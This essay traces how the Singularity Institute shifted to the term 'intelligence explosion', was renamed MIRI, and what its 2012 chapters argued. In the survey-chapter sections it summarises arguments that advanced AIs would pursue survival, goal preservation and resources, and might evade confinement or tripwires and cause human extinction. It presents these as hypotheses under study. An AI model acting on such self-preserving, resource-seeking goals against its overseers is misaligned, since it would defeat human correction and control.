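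The description of the intelligence explosion became narrower and more cautious. Yudkowsky's loop of self-improvement had included people with brain–computer interfaces, but Muehlhauser's involved only a machine. Muehlhauser also wrote that people "may" one day design such a machine and that runaway improvement "could" follow, whereas Good had written "unquestionably".

He also left out Yudkowsky's condition that each improvement must lead, on average, to more than one further improvement. This made the account easier to read, but the condition determines whether the loop runs away or dies out. One reader of the draft noticed the gap and asked how anyone knew that raising intelligence doesn't become exponentially harder, which would slow the loop or stop it at a low level. Another commenter thought that counterarguments didn't belong in an FAQ answer.

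Before describing the loop of self-improvement, Muehlhauser wrote that "every year, computers surpass human abilities in new ways" and gave examples. A program written in 1956 proved mathematical theorems and found a more elegant proof of one than Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had. Deep Blue won at chess in 1997, IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and a robot called Adam formed and tested its own hypotheses about yeast.

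That sentence describes a trend, but Good's argument doesn't depend on one. The examples make it more believable that machines will someday be better than people at designing AI, but none of these programs were, and the list gives no reason to think that the loop would run away once it started. So the Institute's case for an intelligence explosion was still persuasive partly because of the general progress of technology, though it didn't include a growth curve or a predicted date.

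MIRI kept the list after dropping the question it was meant to answer. Its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* opens with "What is the intelligence explosion?", followed by Good's passage from 1965. The words "The argument is this" then introduce the same examples, from the 1956 program to Watson, in nearly the same wording. This FAQ is probably the older *Singularity FAQ* under a new name. The first note in its first answer is number 13, as if an editor had cut an earlier passage with twelve notes.

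The new term made the FAQ's explanation simpler. "What is the intelligence explosion?" has one answer, which the FAQ can give without first explaining the several meanings of "Singularity."

### The retitled book

Muehlhauser's online book began in 2011 as *Facing the Singularity*. It combined his own story with chapters on clear thinking and the dangers of AI. A blogger, in a post also called *Facing the Singularity* (2 January 2012), read it as a warning that people might be struggling to survive in as little as ten years, and proposed banning research on AI and robotics. This reader, at least, recognized the book's concern with dangerous machines despite the word "Singularity" in its title.

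The surviving evidence suggests that the book became *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* in 2013. The Computer History Museum's *Luke Muehlhauser*, a biography from his time as executive director of the Singularity Institute, lists it under the old title. Muehlhauser also used the old title when he answered questions on Reddit as the Institute's chief executive. The book's "About" page, in which Muehlhauser (2013) describes himself as the former director of MIRI, gives 2013 as the year of publication. He therefore probably changed the title around the time the Institute changed its name on 30 January, or some months later.

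The chapters also moved from a site named after the old title to IntelligenceExplosion.com, the landing page of 2011. Each address still contained a year and a chapter name. The last chapter, "Engineering Utopia", has 2012 in its new address, so Muehlhauser had very likely finished the text before he renamed the book. The book already contained Good's phrase by then, as Muehlhauser mentions on the *Facing the Intelligence Explosion discussion page* that he withdrew and rewrote a "Facing the Singularity" chapter called "Intelligence Explosion".

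All the surviving versions of the opening start with the prediction that machines will surpass human intelligence and ability sometime this century, but they differ after that.

| Where the opening appears | Name for the event | Its importance | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion page | None, but "the human era will be over" | Greatest in "Earth's history" | Absent |
| First chapter | The "Singularity" | Greatest in "our history" | Named and set aside |
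| Front page | The "intelligence explosion" | Greatest in "our history" | Absent |

Some of these differences are unrelated to terminology. One reader disliked the phrase about the end of the human era, because people might live on after a good outcome. Another asked whether the event would matter more than the origin of life, and Muehlhauser replied that he had changed the sentence. He also became more confident. On the discussion page he wrote that handling the event wisely "may be" the most important thing people can ever do, and he changed this to "will be" in the other two versions.

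Muehlhauser's retitled book, *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, uses two names for machines overtaking people. In the first chapter, *My Own Story*, he calls it "the 'Singularity'" and has to add that it doesn't depend on Kurzweil's "particular vision of an 'accelerating change' Singularity". On the front page he calls it "the 'intelligence explosion'" and doesn't mention Kurzweil. The new name didn't need the disclaimer, which supports the view that the Institute's staff wanted a clearer term.

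But the change made the sentence less accurate. Human engineers could slowly improve machines over fifty years until the machines surpassed human intelligence, without any machine ever redesigning itself. That event would fit the Institute's old definition of the Singularity but not Good's phrase. Muehlhauser put the new label on the old idea, although the book as a whole does give reasons to expect runaway self-improvement.

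The first chapter suggests that Muehlhauser was also concerned about reputation. He imagined a critic who thought he had lost his Christian faith and been seduced by "Singularitarianism" as a replacement. He also imagined readers of his earlier blog, about atheism, who had found "the Singularity stuff" kooky until they saw him take it seriously. Commenters on the discussion page shared the concern, and one called "it's like a religion" the most common criticism of the idea. This doesn't prove that he renamed the book to escape ridicule, and the retitled text still includes both passages with the same wording.

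A reader called Dannil objected to the new title on the discussion page. Dannil found "intelligence" serious enough for the name of a research institute but lacking in emotional appeal, and thought "explosion" sounded mostly negative. The old title "would sell more copies", in Dannil's view, because "singularity" had decades of hype behind it from science fiction, Kurzweil and the Institute itself. Dannil saw the renaming as a "political" move to distance MIRI from some of that hype. This is an outsider's guess about the motive, but the Institute was indeed giving up a word that people recognised.

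### The retitled chapter on machine ethics

Muehlhauser also wrote an academic chapter with his colleague Louie Helm, in which almost nothing changed except the label. They published its abstract, titled *The Singularity and Machine Ethics*, on the blog of the collection *Singularity Hypotheses* on 18 November 2011 (Muehlhauser and Helm 2011). The chapter kept that title through the draft of 26 February 2012 and the preprint that Muehlhauser shared at the end of March.

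The Institute also kept the chapter's title in print. The book (Eden and colleagues) has a 2012 copyright, but the publisher's page dates the hardcover to 13 April 2013, ten weeks after the Institute changed its name. The chapter gives the authors' affiliation as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, though Muehlhauser's e-mail address still ends in "singularity.org", so somebody had updated the Institute's name before publication without changing the chapter's title.

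MIRI's own copy has the title *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* and a note that it "contains minor changes". The changes in the opening sections are minor. The copy spells out "50 years" as "fifty years", adds Good's initials, and numbers the sections. The abstract is the same. The copy's suggested citation places the new title in the Springer book, but the book's table of contents lists only the old one.

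The argument gives little reason to prefer either title. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a "Golem Genie", an unstoppable being that demands a consistent set of moral principles within fifty years and will then enforce them, literally and forever, throughout the universe. If it receives none, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory anyone tells it.

They then test several theories on a machine with the same powers:

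- If its goal is to maximise pleasure, it might fill the region around it with tiny digital minds, each repeating one blissful experience.
- If its goal is to minimise human suffering, it could painlessly kill everyone.
- If its goal is to satisfy human desires, it might find it easiest to rewire people so that they want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground.

Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that human values are complex and hard to specify. They recommend looking to ideal preference theories, which start from what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. The danger they describe comes from great power combined with a badly specified goal. In the introduction, they mention an intelligence explosion as one way for a machine to get that power, but the thought experiment would work just as well if people had built the machine gradually.

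Muehlhauser and Helm worried about the word "intelligence", because people associate it with good qualities such as honesty and reliability, and so may assume that a very intelligent machine would be good. They cited the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall, who took the lower crime rates of people with high IQs as partial evidence that machines may be more moral than humans. To avoid such associations, they replaced "superintelligence" with "machine superoptimizer", meaning a machine that is very good at achieving its goals, whatever they are. MIRI nevertheless put "intelligence" in the paper's title when it replaced "singularity", a word hardly used in the opening sections, with "intelligence explosion".

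Academic respectability doesn't explain the new title very well either. The chapter had already appeared in a scholarly book under the old title, alongside another Institute chapter with "Intelligence Explosion" in its title. One reader of the draft thought Muehlhauser and Helm had written it so well that the Institute now had a realistic chance of attracting mainstream academic interest. MIRI may simply have wanted its papers to match its new vocabulary.

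The chapter still used "intelligence explosion" and "singularity" as synonyms. In both versions, the abstract ends with the hope of finding a machine ethics for "an intelligence explosion or 'technological singularity'". Muehlhauser also equated the terms in *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*, writing that the singularity the Institute was talking about "is intelligence explosion, not accelerating change".

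The editors of the Springer book instead treated the intelligence explosion as the cause of the singularity. In their overview, accelerating progress in computing leads to superintelligent software, and this singularity "results from" an intelligence explosion. They had combined two of the ideas that Yudkowsky separated in 2007. Muehlhauser and Helm's abstract, a hundred pages later, uses the two terms as names for the same thing.

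## The 2012 survey chapter on the evidence for an intelligence explosion

Another chapter in the same book had Good's phrase in its title from the start. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) surveyed the arguments for newcomers and for specialists who knew only part of the subject. Anna Salamon was Muehlhauser's colleague at the Institute. The two authors make three claims:

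1. People have a substantial chance of creating human-level AI before 2100.
2. If they do, there is a good chance that an intelligence explosion will then produce vastly superhuman AI.
3. An uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit them enormously.

Only the first claim includes a date. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2300 can reject that claim and still accept the other two.

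### A title from January 2011

The title is older than Muehlhauser's time at the Institute. In January 2011 the blog for the planned book published an abstract by Salamon and Nick Bostrom, *The Intelligence Explosion*, which credited the term to Good and never used the word "singularity" in its own text. Muehlhauser arrived that April, and the public debate about a new name for the Institute came later, so the title can't have come from the renaming. It also did little to distance Salamon and Bostrom from the word "singularity", since they were writing for a book called *Singularity Hypotheses*.

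Salamon and Bostrom had already stated that their case did not depend on Moore's law or on any model of technological change, but they still began with a history of growth. Early humans needed about a million years to add enough productive capacity to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC this took two centuries, and in the modern world economy it takes ninety minutes. They used these figures only to show that innovation may not continue at today's pace. The printed chapter omits this history.

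Muehlhauser and Salamon used the word "singularity" again in an early draft, which Muehlhauser posted in pieces for comment. They called "the singularity" a matter of great practical interest and answered objections to it. One reader complained that the word appeared without a definition. In the published version, the same passage is about objections to AI and to the possibility of an intelligence explosion. The complaint, which may not have caused the change, was about clarity, not respectability.

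### What the authors do not assume

Muehlhauser and Salamon say early on that they won't defend several claims people associate with "singularity". They do not assume that Moore's law will continue, that better hardware determines progress in software, or that faster computers think faster. They also do not assume that technological trends are exponential (here they cite Kurzweil) or that progress in AI will speed up.

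This separates their argument from what Eden and colleagues call the "Argument from Acceleration" and present as the main case for a singularity. Its premises are that technological progress has long been accelerating, that it will probably go on accelerating for at least several decades, and that continued acceleration would transform bodies, minds and societies. The conclusion is that such a transformation is likely. In a later chapter, Theodore Modis disputes the premise that the acceleration will continue. His objection, if correct, defeats the Argument from Acceleration but not the argument in the survey chapter.

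The editors also identify a singularity hypothesis by two features, acceleration and discontinuity. The chapter meets this test only in an odd way, because acceleration is part of its conclusion, not a premise. Under its argument, progress could slow for decades before the first human-level AI and still accelerate rapidly afterwards.

Muehlhauser and Salamon appeal to "convergent outcomes" instead of a trend. These are outcomes that can come about along many different paths, such as the evolution of eyes and the emergence of markets. They can be more likely than detailed stories. A story with ten steps, each 90 per cent likely given the steps before it, has only a 35 per cent chance of coming true. An outcome with five independent routes, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, has a 67 per cent chance of happening. The weakness of this argument is that the routes may not be independent,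 since a war or a lasting ban could close every route to AI at once.

Despite these disclaimers, Muehlhauser and Salamon kept the older word. Their second sentence gives "technological singularity" as another name for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers (2012), in *The singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries on his article, put the terms in the opposite order: "A singularity (or an intelligence explosion)". Muehlhauser and Salamon seem to have worried less about the word itself than about the claims readers would attach to it. If they had thought the word would discredit them with academics, they probably would not have put it in their opening paragraph.

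The disclaimers didn't help every reader. Before the preprint came out in March 2012, Muehlhauser asked for comments on the full text in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*. One reader had never read an article about AI and had no picture of Kurzweil's curves for the disclaimers to correct. This reader wrote that Muehlhauser and Salamon seemed "on the defensive from the beginning", and didn't know what it meant not to assume Moore's law.

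Another commenter objected to Good's phrase because they, like Tyler, thought the explosion had already begun, just as a nuclear explosion begins at critical mass rather than when the bomb casing shatters. In this view, reserving the name for the future makes people expect a sudden ignition point that will never come. So "intelligence explosion" also had misleading associations, though different ones from "singularity".

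### What counts as intelligence

Muehlhauser and Salamon start from a definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who surveyed the cognitive sciences and found that most definitions come down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The chapter's name for this ability is "optimization power". But suppose that two agents achieve the same goals equally well and one needs far more time and computing to do it. The thriftier agent seems more intelligent. So the authors follow Yudkowsky and divide:

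intelligence = optimization power ÷ resources used

The chapter gives no units, but made-up numbers can illustrate the formula. A machine with an optimization power of 10 that uses 2 units of resources scores 5. If its owners double the hardware to 4 units and its power rises to 12, it scores 3, so by this definition it has become less intelligent even though it can do more than before.

One of Muehlhauser's commenters noted that extra computing power, the first advantage on the chapter's list of ways for AIs to become "vastly more intelligent" than people, increases optimization power but not intelligence. Another said that bacteria might turn out to be smarter than humans, since they achieve little but use almost no resources. The printed chapter has a note conceding the point about computing power.

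This concession makes the phrase "intelligence explosion" in the title narrower than the argument. An AI that earned money, bought computers, and used them to earn more could become enormously powerful without any rise in "intelligence" as Muehlhauser and Salamon define it. They would still regard that AI as dangerous. Their argument depends on runaway growth in optimization power, and better design is only one way to get it.

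One purpose of the chapter's definition of intelligence is to keep consciousness out of the discussion. A chess program pursues its goal effectively whether or not it experiences anything. The chapter uses "AI" to mean a system that matches or exceeds human intelligence in virtually every domain of interest. IBM's Watson doesn't qualify, because it would be helpless if someone dropped it in a pond or asked it to do original science, even with a month's warning.

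### Fifty-six years without AI

To defend the first claim, Muehlhauser and Salamon had to discuss when AI might arrive without relying on a growth curve. They found fault with nearly all the usual forecasting methods. Experts forecast little better than laypeople. Hardware trends can't be used to predict when the software will be ready. They are more useful for predicting whole brain emulation, the detailed copying of a human brain into a computer, because the software already exists in the brain as a product of evolution. Measuring how much of human ability machines have matched is also unreliable because progress can be sudden, just as a child who can't do calculus for sixteen years may learn it quickly at seventeen.

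One of their methods uses only the failures to build AI so far. Serious researchers first thought AI might be close at the time of the 1956 Dartmouth conference. The method treats each year since then as a toss of a weighted coin, with AI arriving the first time the coin comes up "AI". Nobody knows the weighting, but 56 failures in a row are evidence about it. If the yearly chance of AI is p, the probability of that record is (1 − p)^56.

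| Yearly chance of AI | Probability of 56 years without it |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10^−56 |
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 57% |
| 0.0001% | 99.99% |

The 56 years without AI count heavily against a yearly chance of 10 per cent or more that it will arrive. They hardly distinguish a yearly chance of one in a hundred from one in a million, because 56 years without success would be unsurprising at either rate. "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" concluded that AI would almost certainly not arrive in the next minute and probably not in the next year, but could arrive in the coming decades.

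Turning this into a probability for the century requires a starting assumption about how the coin is weighted. Muehlhauser and Salamon mention Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes every weighting is equally likely, but don't apply it. Under that rule, after n failures, the chance of at least one success in the next m tosses is m/(n + m + 1). With 56 failures and 88 years left until 2100, this gives 61 per cent.

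Muehlhauser and Salamon admit that the result depends on when the tossing begins. The chance is 58 per cent if it begins with Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, but 95 per cent if it begins with the first conference on artificial general intelligence in 2008, because there have been only four failures since then. They offer the model only as a starting point, to be revised in the light of other evidence.

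A constant yearly chance is also hard to reconcile with another of the chapter's examples. A man digging a ten-kilometre ditch at 100 metres a day will need 100 days. If twenty equally fast diggers join him after the first day, the whole job takes less than six days, and the example also gives them backhoes, which would shorten it further. Likewise, the early failures to build AI are a poor guide to later decades if those decades contain far more research than the 56 years after Dartmouth.

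"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" lists growing computing power, larger datasets, more scientists and the money to be made by replacing workers as possible accelerators of AI. It also lists possible "speed bumps": an end to Moore's law, discoveries becoming harder to make, the collapse of society, or a decision not to build AI. So trends still have some bearing on when AI might arrive, though not on what it would do afterwards.

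The reader who was new to AI couldn't see how the chapter's conclusion about the century followed from all this. The published chapter relies partly on two theoretical results. The first is Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The second is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved the change is useful.

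The AIXI results are weak grounds for a forecast because they define an ideal learner without showing how close anyone was to a practical one. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and the approximation cited in the chapter had learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker, and Pac-Man.

Muehlhauser and Salamon concluded that it was a mistake to be 90 per cent confident either that AI would arrive within the century or that it wouldn't. In late 2026, their warning against confidence that it wouldn't looks much the safer of the two. AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes seriously the possibility that such help could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a few years. Most of the advance in AI came from neural networks trained on huge datasets, not from AIXI or brain emulation. Muehlhauser and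 Salamon had mentioned both neural networks and huge datasets among the things that could accelerate progress.

The coin model has held up less well, because it counts only failures and can't reflect progress short of complete success. If one judges that no system yet matches people in virtually every domain, there have now been 70 failures, and Laplace's rule puts the chance of success by 2100 at 51 per cent, ten points lower than in 2012.

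### Why human-level AI might not stay at that level

The chapter's case for the second claim starts from the differences between brains and computers. Muehlhauser and Salamon list seven advantages that a digital mind might have:

- **Size.** A human brain has 85 to 100 billion neurons and has to fit inside a skull. A digital one could fill a warehouse.
- **Communication speed.** Signals travel along nerve fibres at 75 metres a second at most, and programs can move to faster hardware.
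- **Serial depth.** Neurons fire so slowly that the brain can't quickly carry out a computation of more than about 100 successive steps.
- **Copying.** After the first AI, each further one costs only the hardware to run it.
- **Editing.** Engineers could change one setting in a digital mind, test the result and undo it.
- **Shared goals.** A hundred copies of one worker could pursue a single aim without the usual conflicts.
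- **Rationality.** Designers could build a machine that always follows through on its best plan.

The evidence for these advantages varies considerably in strength. On size, the chapter notes that human brains are about 3.5 times as large as those of chimpanzees, and that brain size and IQ correlate at about 0.35 among people. That correlation accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, and it comes from differences in size far smaller than the difference between a human brain and one the size of a warehouse.

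Copying is better supported, because businesses already do something similar. When the pharmacy chain CVS improves its system for ordering prescriptions, it can install the improvement in more than 4,000 stores. A course improves only the worker who takes it, but if an AI became 10 per cent better at earning money, copies of it could replace every less capable AI on the same hardware. One of Muehlhauser's commenters doubted that research would benefit as much, because identical minds would neglect the same ideas. The commenter's example was a billion Einsteins, who might all ignore quantum physics.

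These advantages alone don't produce an intelligence explosion, since human engineers could still do all the designing. An explosion requires machines to work on improving machines, and the chapter next explains why they would have reason to.

The chapter draws on Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argue that almost any final goal gives an advanced AI the same intermediate goals. Whether its goal is to cure diseases or to count grains of sand, it will do better if it survives, keeps its present goals, acquires resources and becomes more intelligent. An AI that is better than people at designing AI, and has the goal of becoming more intelligent, will probably try to improve itself. Each success then improves "the intelligence that does the improving", which helps the AI make further improvements.

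The chapter adds a motive to Good's argument, which showed that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one but not that it would. It also broadens "self-improvement" to include an AI editing its own program, writing a separate successor, or working with other AIs on the next generation. One commenter on the draft thought this part built a lot of speculation on little evidence. The motive may matter less than it seems, since a company that owned such a machine would have strong reasons to order it to design a better one.

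A motive doesn't fix the gap in Good's argument, however, because the gains could still shrink from one round to the next. Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote only that the machines "may be able" to create a rapid cascade. They set aside how fast the cascade would be and whether one AI or many would prevail. Salamon and Bostrom had been bolder in 2011, when they thought relatively few scenarios would be slow.

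### The last few per cent of the work

The chapter's most useful account of timing is in a footnote. Muehlhauser and Salamon, citing work by Hanson, point out that while an AI can do only some of the tasks in designing an AI, the tasks left to people limit the speed of the whole process. Raising the AI's share of the tasks from 98 to 99 per cent therefore speeds up the process much more than raising it from 50 to 51 per cent.

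The chapter does not give a formula for the speed-up, but there is a short one. Let f be the share of design work, measured in human working time, that the AI can do. If the AI does that share almost instantly, people still need the remaining 1 − f of the time, so the whole job goes at most 1/(1 − f) times as fast. If the AI is only s times as fast as people, the speed-up is 1/(1 − f + f/s). Computer engineers use the same reasoning, called Amdahl's law, to work out the gain from running part of a program in parallel.

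| Share of work done by AI | Speed-up if AI is almost instant | Speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.98 |
| 51% | 2.04 | 2.02 |
| 98% | 50 | 34 |
| 99% | 100 | 50 |
| 100% | No limit from human work | 100 |

If a design would take people 100 months and an AI does half of the work, 50 months of work remain, and raising the AI's share by one percentage point saves one of those 50 months. When the AI does 98 per cent of the work, only two months remain, so one more percentage point saves half of the remaining time.

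Steady progress could therefore lead to a sudden change. If AI took over one more percentage point of the work every year, starting at 50 per cent, then after ten years design would go only 2.5 times as fast as it would with people alone. After 48 years it would go 50 times as fast, and a year later 100 times as fast. A forecaster who extended the curve of the first ten years would miss nearly all of this increase. This example is a better reason to distrust smooth extrapolation than any of the chapter's opening disclaimers.

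The formula assumes that the remaining tasks take people as long as before, although a company could move its idle engineers onto them. It also counts only work that somebody has to do, but experiments and factories take time too, as Tyler argued. If experiments take up 10 per cent of the schedule and AI can't shorten them, the project can never go more than ten times as fast. In the table's last column, design stays at 100 times the human pace unless the AI also gets better at designing, so a large speed-up isn't by itself an explosion.

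### McDermott's objection

Chalmers had written that AI would lead to an intelligence explosion if people produced it by an "extendible method", meaning one they could easily improve to get more intelligent systems. In *Theorem (informal statement)*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2012) argued from the theory of computation that no such methods exist unless P = NP.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can *check* that quickly. Most computer scientists believe the two differ, which would mean that some solutions are easy to check but very hard to find. An "NP-complete" problem is one of the hardest in NP, and a fast general method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

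Muehlhauser and Salamon answered in a footnote that McDermott's version of an extendible method has to produce, at each step, a program that quickly solves every problem in an NP-complete class up to a certain size, with the size growing at each step. They agreed with him that P and NP probably differ. But they argued that an intelligence explosion requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms people, who can't solve all those problems quickly either.

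The answer is sound but limited. A delivery company can beat its competitors by finding a shorter route through 1,000 towns than theirs, even if it never finds the shortest one. McDermott's theorem therefore doesn't make an intelligence explosion impossible.

Computational difficulty could still slow self-improvement. Suppose that each extra unit of some ability doubles the computing it requires. A machine that makes itself a thousand times as powerful then gains about ten units, and a second thousandfold improvement adds ten more. That machine might well outperform every human, but its progress wouldn't look much like an explosion. The footnote shows only that a proof of impossibility fails, which is easier than showing that the gains stay large.

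### Control, and Hanson's reply

The third claim follows from the list of intermediate goals. An AI that wants resources and has no particular concern for people may use up what they need to live. Muehlhauser and Salamon state this with varying confidence. In the chapter's abstract they write that an uncontrolled explosion "could" destroy everything people value, but in the middle of the chapter they call human extinction the "default outcome".

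Muehlhauser and Salamon found problems with every remedy. Programmers could confine the AI or fit it with tripwires that shut it down, but that would pit human intelligence against superhuman intelligence. Programmers could instead build an AI that only answers questions, but another team might soon build a less restricted one. A "Nanny AI", which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had suggested to hold off the singularity while people worked out what they wanted, would itself need precise and stable goals. Muehlhauser and Salamon preferred a "Friendly AI" with desirable goals from the outset, and they recommended that safety research run ahead of capability research.

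Eden and colleagues printed a two-page reply by Hanson, who largely ignored the evidence for an intelligence explosion and said that it hardly mattered. He argued that human power has grown at an increasing rate throughout history, and that values have changed faster as power grew faster. People whose lifespans are no longer than before therefore see more change in their lifetimes and are more likely to dislike the values of powerful younger generations. Hanson saw the authors' fear of AI as a case of this old conflict. He quoted their description of the danger, replacing "machines" with "descendants".

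His reply brought accelerating change back into an argument from which it had been carefully removed. If he was right, the distinction between the two schools did not matter to anyone worried about the future, since either kind of change would bring stronger successors with different values.

Hanson called Muehlhauser and Salamon's remedy "value totalitarianism". He thought they wanted to give up growth in capability until they had complete control of values, much as political totalitarians give up economic growth to keep control of society. He doubted that this was feasible and disliked the concentration of power it would require, but he still thought it was one of the responses worth considering.

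Hanson was right that the authors were wary of whole brain emulations, which the chapter lists among the systems that might have no clear place for desirable goals. A later defender objected that they were wary only of AI loosely inspired by the brain, not of actual human brains running on computers. The objection appears in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*, a web page that reprints Hanson's reply with discussion. Hanson was also right that the plan might involve stopping everybody else, because the authors hoped that a Friendly AI could permanently prevent the creation of unsafe ones.

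The comparison with descendants is weaker. As noted in a response on the same page, one could also call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus a "descendant", and nobody would conclude that it deserves a child's freedom to choose its values. Hanson needed to show that AIs would resemble children in the ways that matter. Muehlhauser and Salamon had answered an earlier version of his argument in a footnote, saying that conflicts between generations have never threatened to wipe out the human species, while a conflict with AIs might.

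Hanson objects to the second claim more directly in his other work. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, called him one of the best-informed critics of a "local" intelligence explosion, in which one small team and its AI start with tiny resources and, after a big discovery in software design, rapidly pull ahead. The 2012 chapter mentions this dispute in one sentence and declines to take a side, so its authors and Hanson, their critic in print, never argued about their biggest disagreement.

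## Renaming the Singularity Institute as MIRI

While the survey chapter was on its way to print, Muehlhauser was looking for a new name for the Institute. On 19 June 2012 he asked LessWrong's readers for ideas in *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*. He told them about a possible supporter who had come across the Institute's old website and sent its short summary to an AI researcher to find out if the Institute was serious. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and replied with a critique of Kurzweil's curves, apparently without reading the summary, which contained nothing about accelerating change.

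Muehlhauser also mentioned a friend in Britain who never used the word "singularity" when talking about the dangers of AI. The people this friend knew thought the accelerating-change singularity was "a bit mental".

The AI researcher had rejected a thesis that the Institute didn't hold, a misunderstanding that a clearer name might have prevented. The friend's acquaintances thought the singularity was silly, which is a problem of reputation. Muehlhauser treated these problems as one when he asked how often the Institute missed out on smart people who thought it was "arguing for Kurzweil's curves". They are hard to separate in practice, because people were mistaking the Institute's view for one they already looked down on.

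He offered four names as a first attempt: "The I.J. Good Institute", "The Center for AI Safety", "A.I. Impacts Research" and "Beneficial Architectures Research".

Muehlhauser wrote that renaming the Institute hadn't originally been his idea and that it "almost certainly" wouldn't happen within the next year. For the time being, he wanted to collect suggestions and do some market testing.

### What LessWrong's readers thought

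One reader had seen "a prestigious academic type" dismiss the Institute out of hand because of its name. Another could imagine a famous researcher or donor who supported the Institute's work but didn't want the word "Singularity" next to their own name.

A sceptic replied that the Institute was considering "an expensive and risky move on the basis of mere anecdote". Perhaps the AI researcher had only skimmed the summary, which contained a line about AI that would "snowball" through a cascade of self-improvements. To a hurried reader, this sounds a lot like accelerating change. If so, a new name wouldn't have helped much. The sceptic suggested keeping the old name and adding a tagline such as "Pioneering safe-AI research", which would cost almost nothing.

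Someone else pointed out that Muehlhauser knew about this case only because the supporter had told the Institute. People who saw the name and lost interest would never write in to say so. The anecdotes could therefore represent many lost supporters or hardly any.

Another reader doubted that a better name would have won over the prestigious academic, since many of the Institute's premises seemed more far-fetched than the singularity. A new name might persuade an academic to start reading, but it wouldn't make the Institute's argument more convincing.

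Several readers thought the old name had value because it attracted people interested in accelerating change, some of them clever and comfortable with strange ideas. One proposed moving most of the staff into a new organisation for AI risk and leaving the Singularity Institute to run the Summit. Another liked the idea but objected that the Summit provided much of the revenue. A third suggested selling the naming rights to a technology company, which might produce a name like "The IBM Institute for AI Safety". Within six months the Institute sold its old name.

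The most hostile commenter thought an off-putting name served the public by making a crackpot organisation easy to spot. This commenter also thought "Center for AI Safety" would be a lie, since the Institute did nothing about the safety of self-driving cars or any other ordinary AI. A second reader disliked the tone but agreed that switching to a more euphemistic name looks suspicious, so a new name could also damage the Institute's credibility.

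Readers seemed to like "The Center for AI Safety" best of the four names. One thought "The I.J. Good Institute" was the most prestigious, but others expected outsiders to think that Good had founded it, or to read "Good" as an adjective and expect a charity or a religious group. One guessed that "exactly zero" of their friends outside LessWrong had heard of Good. A reader also suggested a few "semi-serious" names containing Good's phrase "intelligence explosion", including "Center for Reducing Intelligence Explosion Risks", or CRIER.

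The reader who told the story about the academic advised against words such as "safety" and "friendly", which might remind people of Hollywood films, and preferred a name that suggested advanced technical research, like that of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Another reader argued for a very general name. If GiveWell, which compares charities, were called "GiveToMalariaCauses", this reader said, outsiders would suspect that it had picked its cause first and looked for reasons afterwards. Both ideas came up again in January.

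### Confusion with Singularity University

Muehlhauser's post was about Kurzweil's ideas and didn't mention Singularity University. But the Institute later said it changed its name because people confused it with the university. If nobody had complained about this confusion before the two organisations made a deal, that explanation would look like an excuse.

Well before the announcement, a reader familiar with academic life complained that academics often couldn't tell the Institute from Kurzweil's projects. The reader said they thought Singularity University, which charged $25,000 for two months, was some sort of scam, and assumed the Institute was behind it and everything else with "singularity" in its name. The reader wanted to separate the Institute's work on decision theory from all singularity ideas, including the intelligence explosion, so switching to Good's phrase would not have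 been enough.

In June 2012 a commenter on Muehlhauser's post added that people around Singularity University used "Singularity" to mean the university itself, or just next-generation technology, and that some didn't even know Kurzweil's meaning. Two weeks after the renaming, Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Institute, wrote *The Singularity Wars* (2013), a short history of the two organisations. He remembered the university's graduates saying "I was at Singularity last week", as they might have said "at Harvard".

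Even the founders' generation confused the organisations with each other. Muehlhauser replied to Fox that, as far as he could tell from the minutes, Kurzweil had been on the Institute's board for some time without knowing it.

Someone who handled press for the Institute said that almost every journalist mixed up the two names. After the Institute sold the Summit, a man to whom it had briefly explained the sale replied as if it had bought the conference, and suggested that it might be interested in his product.

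### The sale of the Summit

Singularity University first asked about buying the Summit in late 2011, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), about half a year before Muehlhauser's post. The university was buying properties with "Singularity" in their names. On 14 November 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought Singularity Hub, a group of websites about new technology, and on 6 December it announced that it had bought the Summit.

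Singularity University's press release (2012) is the fullest public account of the terms. The university would "also acquire the Singularity Institute brand, including the singularity.org domain". The Institute would continue "under a new brand to be determined" and help produce the Summit in some later years.

The Institute described the deal more gently to its supporters. MIRI's *2012 winter matching challenge* (2012), a fundraising appeal published the same day, lists a new name and website among the plans for the coming months, "as part of" the university's purchase. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) adds that the purpose was "to reduce brand confusion". Supporters could learn from these notices that the Institute had agreed to change its name, but not that it had sold the old one.

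Muehlhauser was tactful in the press release too, saying that the meaning of "Singularity" had "broadened" since 2000. In June he had written that most people now knew the word in a sense the Institute didn't intend, and that it might be keeping away the people the Institute wanted to reach.

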